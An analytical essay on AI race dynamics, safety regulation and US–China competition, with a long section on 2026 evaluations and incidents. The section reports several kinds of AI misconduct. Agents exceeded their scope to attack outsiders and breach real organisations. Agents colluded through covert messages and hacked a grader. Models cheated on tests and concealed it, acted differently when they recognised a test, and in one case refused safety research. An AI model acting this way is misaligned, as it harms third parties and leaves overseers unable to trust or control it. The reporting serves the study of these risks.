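For example, two fully hostile teams with μ = 1 might both start at a safety level of 0.8, without knowing their own or each other's capability. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. It loses only 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team can expect half of what it would have got if both had stayed fully safe.

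With *n* teams, the safety level they settle on is μ / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
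| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely, though extra teams can have the opposite effect if skill matters more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks with safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

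This seems to count against laws that make developers publish what their models can do. But *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that knowledge of rivals has two opposing effects, because competitors may also discover that they are too far apart for a gamble to be worthwhile. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* also happens only once, so nobody can respond to a rival who slows down, but real companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. The paper also assumes that safety work always slows development, whereas some of it, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the product better.

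### Two newer models

The original report became a journal article, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in *AI and Society*. Two of its successors from 2026, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and a preprint, have not been peer reviewed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

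This sounds irrational, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion, the chance of disaster is 60%, and each firm counts a disaster as a loss of $2 trillion. A firm that stays in the race expects

0.4 × 0.2 × $1 trillion − 0.6 × $2 trillion = −$1.12 trillion

If it leaves and the risk falls only to 58%, it expects to lose $1.16 trillion. So it stays, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

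In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This partly answers Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants regulation for selfish reasons, since a company can profit from a rule and still be right that it makes everyone safer. However, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones more support, which is very close to the protected cartel that Andreessen fears. An earlier model by Polborn (2025) had the opposite result. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Because theory is so divided on this point, approving a merger of AI companies on safety grounds would be unwise.

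In the preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. Companies that race spend half their computing power on capability, finish in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow a little and the risk would still be 57%.

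The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then made competition just strong enough for companies in the model to choose that speed, so the model cannot show that real companies race that fast. If the racing risk is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%. But if the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes companies choose the assumed speed, so the model is of little use to someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

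The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits can make each month of development safer, but every company still gains as much as before from going faster. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. This finding should appeal to accelerationists who favour open-source AI. But publishing would slow the race only if companies kept nothing back, and foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

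### Whether competition can make companies careful

Accelerationists reply that competition also restrains developers, because a disaster would destroy a company's own business. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show when this restraint is enough to prevent a race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge about safety advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can hold each other back without government intervention. When the risk is low they race, and in between either can happen.

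This is the best theoretical support for leaving the companies alone, but it applies only when the risk is very high. If profits would grow by 10% a year when both firms raced, and safety knowledge advanced half as fast as racing firms do, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula even two firms acting together would prefer racing until the risk of disaster reached about 5% a year, or roughly 40% over a decade. The firms would accept this much risk because they count only their lost profits.

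Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new models before release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. So a law requiring firms to report on their internal models could help them restrain themselves.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay its release to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. They also find that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar.

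That similarity weakens another accelerationist argument, that many AI systems would keep each other in check. On this view, if hundreds of models have roughly equal abilities and one is used to attack a bank, others will be used to defend it. This is a good reason to prefer several developers to one, and such a defense should work well against ordinary crime. It would work less well if similar training gave all the models the same flaws, or if the attackers released a pathogen.

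Liability, on which most accelerationist proposals rely, could in principle remove the externality by making a developer pay for all the harm it causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how much private liability would make it rational for racing developers to wait. In practice, a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $8 trillion in damages, so it has no financial reason to avoid the last $7 trillion of harm. Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that an insurer could afford to cover. For extinction, the law would have to charge developers in advance for taking the risk, so a court or agency would have to estimate that risk.

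### Whether regulation would hand the lead to China

Andreessen's argument about China in his essay for a16z could persuade even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk because he expects China's government to use AI for authoritarian control at home and to spread that model abroad.

The argument assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. The paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race if this claim becomes widely accepted. But even without aiming at superintelligence, China could catch up through ordinary commercial competition.

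The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag may now be close to four months.

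Other measures make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives a performance gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results in which the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. However, companies choose which tests to publish, and American developers released stronger models within weeks. A gap in months is also more useful here than a gap in percentage points, because the policy question is how long America could slow down without losing its lead.

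If American companies slow down and Chinese companies keep their pace, the time China needs to catch up is the American lead divided by the fractional slowdown. With a seven-month lead and a 10% slowdown, that is 7 / 0.1, or 70 months.

| What American companies do | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Go at half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
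| Go 10% slower | 40 months | 70 months | 140 months |

A month of official testing before each release sets a company back by only one month in total if it trains its next model while officials test the last one. A seven-month lead would shrink to six months and stay there. If the company has to stop work during each test, the delays add up. Competition with China is therefore a very strong argument against an American pause, but a rather weak one against tests or audits that run alongside development.

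A paused leader might keep its place somewhat longer than simple division implies, because a follower that relies on copying would slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. The six and 12 months are both assumptions, again from the AI Futures Project, and Gan derived the 81% from them, but the mechanism is plausible.

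Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk makes the leader's own systems safer but raises the risk for the world, which should worry supporters of regulation. The ceiling mostly delays the final stage of development, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up then. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of the problem.

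### Chips and China's own rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although President Trump relaxed the rules in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips. Such controls give American regulators more time. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Controls also push China to make its own chips and to use its existing ones more efficiently, so the controls may become less effective over time.

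Exempting American companies from safety tests does nothing to stop Chinese companies from copying their discoveries. If Chinese companies depend heavily on those discoveries, protecting the discoveries from theft would preserve the American lead better than the exemptions would. Andreessen's fear of China is also hard to reconcile with his view that open-source AI should face no barriers, because Chinese companies can download an open-source model as soon as it is released.

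China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to register their algorithms and pass a government security assessment. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, which is some evidence against Sacks's prediction that requiring government approval would make America lose the race. But the Chinese rules are largely about political content and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they might slow a company much less than a serious search for dangerous capabilities would.

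### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the fullest case against giving up safety rules to beat China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and notes that companies as well as politicians argue for it. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

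Abiri argues that giving up safeguards for a lead in AI makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation, and a country that races without them ends up more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would be giving up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. Good rules can help companies by making it clear what to expect. And weaker safeguards would leave Americans more exposed to cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control, whichever country built them. If every government deregulates because it expects the others to, they all end up in more danger.

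The last point is the strongest because it rests on the accelerationists' own concern with national security. An American model that escapes its developer's control would threaten Americans even if China had no model as capable.

The best answer to Abiri is that a lead can be short and still last. A rival may copy any one American model within months, but by then there is usually a better one, and Epoch AI's index shows American companies staying in front for three years. The rapid shrinkage that Abiri describes also seems to have stopped, if the 2.7% in the 2026 AI Index is comparable with his 2%. And if AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might matter far more than it does now.

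This answer justifies caring about the lead, but it does not show that safety rules would cause a country to lose it. An accelerationist would still have to argue that a particular rule would delay development by months rather than weeks. Abiri's argument also has a gap. He concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but a country that stops racing needs some assurance that the other will stop too.

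### What an agreement would need

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that such an assurance is possible. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which he argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see how much power it offered, and that an arms-control treaty would then be extremely unstable because either side could break out of it too easily.

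*Agreements Have a Clock* treats this objection as a question of time. If both countries pause, each needs to detect cheating early enough to restart its own development before the other gains a decisive advantage. The two sides can sustain the pause as long as the burden of this monitoring doesn't exceed the benefit they get from the lower risk.

The difficulty grows during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. With more chips, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to nearly 32 months, while a verified commitment by both countries to do more safety research extends it to about 25. These figures rest on assumed values for what each country wants,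 and Gan leaves out a major drawback, that inspectors may learn military secrets. But the pattern suggests that a pause meant to last for years should limit the number of chips as well as model training, as MIRI's draft does.

The United States and China could start with a smaller step despite their distrust of each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Each could then judge whether the other was approaching something dangerous, and inspectors would later know where to look.

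So far the two governments have agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. These measures do not limit training or allow inspections of data centres, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own initiative, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, which would give Beijing at least a reason to wait before responding.

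## Experiments on AI models

Researchers can test whether an AI agent would attack strangers' computers on its own initiative by giving it a task, making every permitted approach fail, and watching what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra in 2026, before OpenAI released it.

### An attack nobody asked for

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by an AI model, in which an agent takes part in a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. The agent usually started with notes on a long series of failed attempts, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so no attack could do any harm. AISI switched off the filters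 that OpenAI uses to block hacking to see what GPT-6 Astra would do without them.

The researchers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses. In these tests, that meant deceiving developers who were not involved in the exercise. AISI set aside the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks by Astra in early trials and ran the other 90 five times each. Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some of these attacks failed because the simulated developer rejected the code. GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios than the other two models.

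Astra invented identities and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It sometimes concluded that the rules did not allow an attack and then carried it out anyway, reasoning that the attack was harmless or that no other option was left.

Astra also requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs of the ten most provocative scenarios. The automated reply was always to use its best judgement, which Astra treated as approval in 44% of runs. A scheming model waiting for its chance would probably not request permission first, so Astra looks more like a model that will break rules to finish a task. This is still misalignment, and a small case of instrumental convergence, because access to other people's software was useful to Astra only for completing the exercise.

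When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An accelerationist could fairly point out that one clear instruction prevented most of the attacks without any law. But such a clear instruction should have prevented all of them, and companies run their agents far more than 49 times, so even the lower rate could lead to many attacks.

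The increase from Sol to Astra is hard to interpret. Many runs ended because the model could not complete a step, such as setting up a false account, so a more capable model would reach the final stage more often even if it were no more willing to attack.

### OpenAI's own verdict

OpenAI reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, rates Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites two tests on which Astra's failures fell to zero. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted serious flags, which mark behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The security company Socket gives the totals in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts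 Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering malicious code to outsiders in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Taking the bait in a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying harmful instructions that other agents post on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |

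The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without removing their cause. Astra passed every artificial trap, but in ordinary coding work its serious flags only halved and its milder ones were about as common as Sol's. A general improvement could also eliminate failures in a simple trap while only reducing them in messy work, so the post goes too far in claiming that this pattern is difficult to explain any other way. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

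Both verdicts can be right, because OpenAI's coding simulation mostly covers routine work, while AISI chose a rare situation in which every permitted approach had failed. A company deciding whether to buy Astra would care more about routine work, but rare situations matter more for existential risk because a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI chose and graded its own tests, and it had a product to sell. But it also rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", a level at which its own rules require strict safeguards, and admits that the model can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to. These admissions make the rest of the report more credible, though an outsider still cannot rerun the coding simulation. An auditor with the access the FRONTIER Act would provide could at least check the records.

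### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user, across 26 kinds of test. Training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

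Some of this improvement may have come from models suspecting that they were being tested, rather than from greater honesty. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers altered the reasoning to remove this awareness, and rarer when they strengthened it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nine tests out of ten, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of tests, and the researchers will underestimate its real rate by a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether o3 behaved this way. The study also cannot show whether training removed the tendency to deceive or taught the models to deceive more carefully. Carlsmith's hope that engineers can remove power-seeking from a model by penalising it faces the same difficulty.

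Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes said it attacked because the setting was artificial, and malicious code can't harm a fictional developer. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of Astra's high score. However, a model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is at stake will do real damage when it is wrong, and Astra was a poor judge of what was real. It once called a file's digital fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, although it had 64, and it sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

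### What artificial scenarios can show

Critics of these experiments argue that researchers create situations that invite bad behaviour and then report that behaviour as a finding. AISI's simulation is open to this objection. The instructions for writing the scenarios described situations likely to bring out the behaviour, and a sample of what the agents saw includes an instruction not to give up if their first approach fails. AISI modelled the simulation on real incidents, including one in which agents attacked outsiders during AISI's own tests. The programmer Simon Willison found that incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their developers' filters.

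He may be right, but unsurprising behaviour can still be dangerous. Developers add filters partly because an unfiltered model will sometimes do what the filters block.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to have a disposition. Sugar in a dry bowl is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, a tendency to attack outsiders when every permitted route has failed is a real property of a model, even if the model rarely gets into that situation. The prompts cannot fully explain the attacks, since Sol attacked much less often than Astra in the same kind of scenario.

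Artificial scenarios do not always produce misbehaviour either, so a model's behaviour in them is some evidence about the model itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier models, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, one of them pre-release. They gave the models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, according to the blog Nexairi Mentis, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research.

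AISI also checked its tests of hacking ability for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the problem, and found that every model had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but these tests were not designed to tempt the models to cheat.

The critics' objection about numbers is stronger. The 29.2% rate comes from situations that AISI created for the test, and it doesn't measure how often real agents get into them. If one task in 10,000 led to a similar dead end, and Astra then attacked at the same rate, about three tasks in 100,000 would end in an attack. The one in 10,000 is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one. Lawmakers don't need it to require companies to test their models, but it is necessary for calculating the probability of catastrophe.

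The trend is also uncertain. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Nine months later it published the Astra results. Models had become more capable by then, but AISI had also learned from real incidents where to look for such behaviour.

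### Breaking into a company

Experiments on misuse measure how much harm a model could help somebody do if it cooperated. AISI's best-known hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that allows five attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts and was the second model to complete the attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Later in the year, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation.

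Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The test's network has stronger security, and the designers planned no route through it. On December 1, AISI announced that two models had solved the test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

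The test was still easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could go unnoticed by a capable security team. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model failed to attack fully hardened targets and was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection.

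Nobody defended the network, so the experiment cannot settle a16z's claim that AI helps defenders as much as attackers. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human criminal. But it weakens Carlsmith's hope that developers could limit the danger by keeping AI poor at hacking, since OpenAI's best models are now good at it.

Cheaper models are also improving. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and that a full-length run costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the filters on Astra may only delay misuse of this kind. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

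### Beginners in a laboratory

The best experiment on biological misuse found much less to worry about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

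Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. This difference is too small to show that either group did better, since two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead.

AI gave some help with the earlier stages. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. From the combined results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

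This trial is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn an ordinary person into a bioweapons expert, but weak evidence that AI gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners with only four hours of training in how to use them. A trained biologist might gain more from a model, because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions, and is also a more plausible perpetrator of a catastrophe.

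### AI as a safety researcher

The most encouraging experiment is about whether AI can help make AI safe. If it can, safety research might keep up with capabilities, and Carlsmith's third premise would become less likely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests this on ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, whose models did the research.

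For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the scientific literature and proposed training methods to correct it in a small model. They tested each idea with about half an hour of training, shared the results, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models on questions the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a further test they did not know about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

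The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a company could afford to try far more ideas with AI.

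In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is promising for developers who will have to use today's models to make stronger ones safe, although the early version had already received some safety training.

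The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, but a less honest agent might have hidden it better.

The larger limitation is that every failure in the study already had a good test. The agents could improve a score and did not have to discover a danger that nobody had thought to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that some important safety questions have no such score, so people would have to judge the answers themselves. Even if the AIs doing the research were honest, they and their supervisors might overlook the same mistakes. A developer that wrongly believed its safety research had succeeded would have no reason to hold back its next model.

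## Incidents in 2026 and the record of self-regulation

For three days in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents were breaking into another company. OpenAI had mistakenly thought the agents were sealed off from the internet, which is a much simpler problem than alignment research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed with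 each other.

METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account. According to the report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

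Within hours, the agents had worked out the secret codes they needed to submit. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts at two other services. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had taken part in the attack and told Hugging Face.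 It told the public on July 21.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed several warnings. In May, during ordinary training, an agent that could not get a data file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

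### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each time, Anthropic had asked the model to find hidden text on a fictional company's network and had told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

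The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further inside. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026.
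- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Some of the intrusions dated back to April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

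### Medicare and a German wiki

On June 18 an unreleased OpenAI model, searching for answers during an evaluation, accessed non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

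| Incident | When the AI acted | When the developer knew | When the victim heard from the developer | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two it reached | July 30 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |

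Another case suggests that OpenAI's delay over Medicare was more than a clerical mistake. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The company replied that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment.

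Legislators could set a deadline for reporting incidents. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline had applied from the moment OpenAI learned of an incident, the company would have missed it for the Medicare incident by at least a week. California's law helps much less with a breach like this, in which nobody was hurt. A reporting deadline would not have helped in June, because the staff who saw the alarm did not realise how serious it was.

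### Rival interpretations

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence and thinks it might be the last one people get. On this view, the incidents are an early, small loss of control. The agents did things their developer had not intended and would have forbidden, and the developer did not stop them because it did not know what they were doing.

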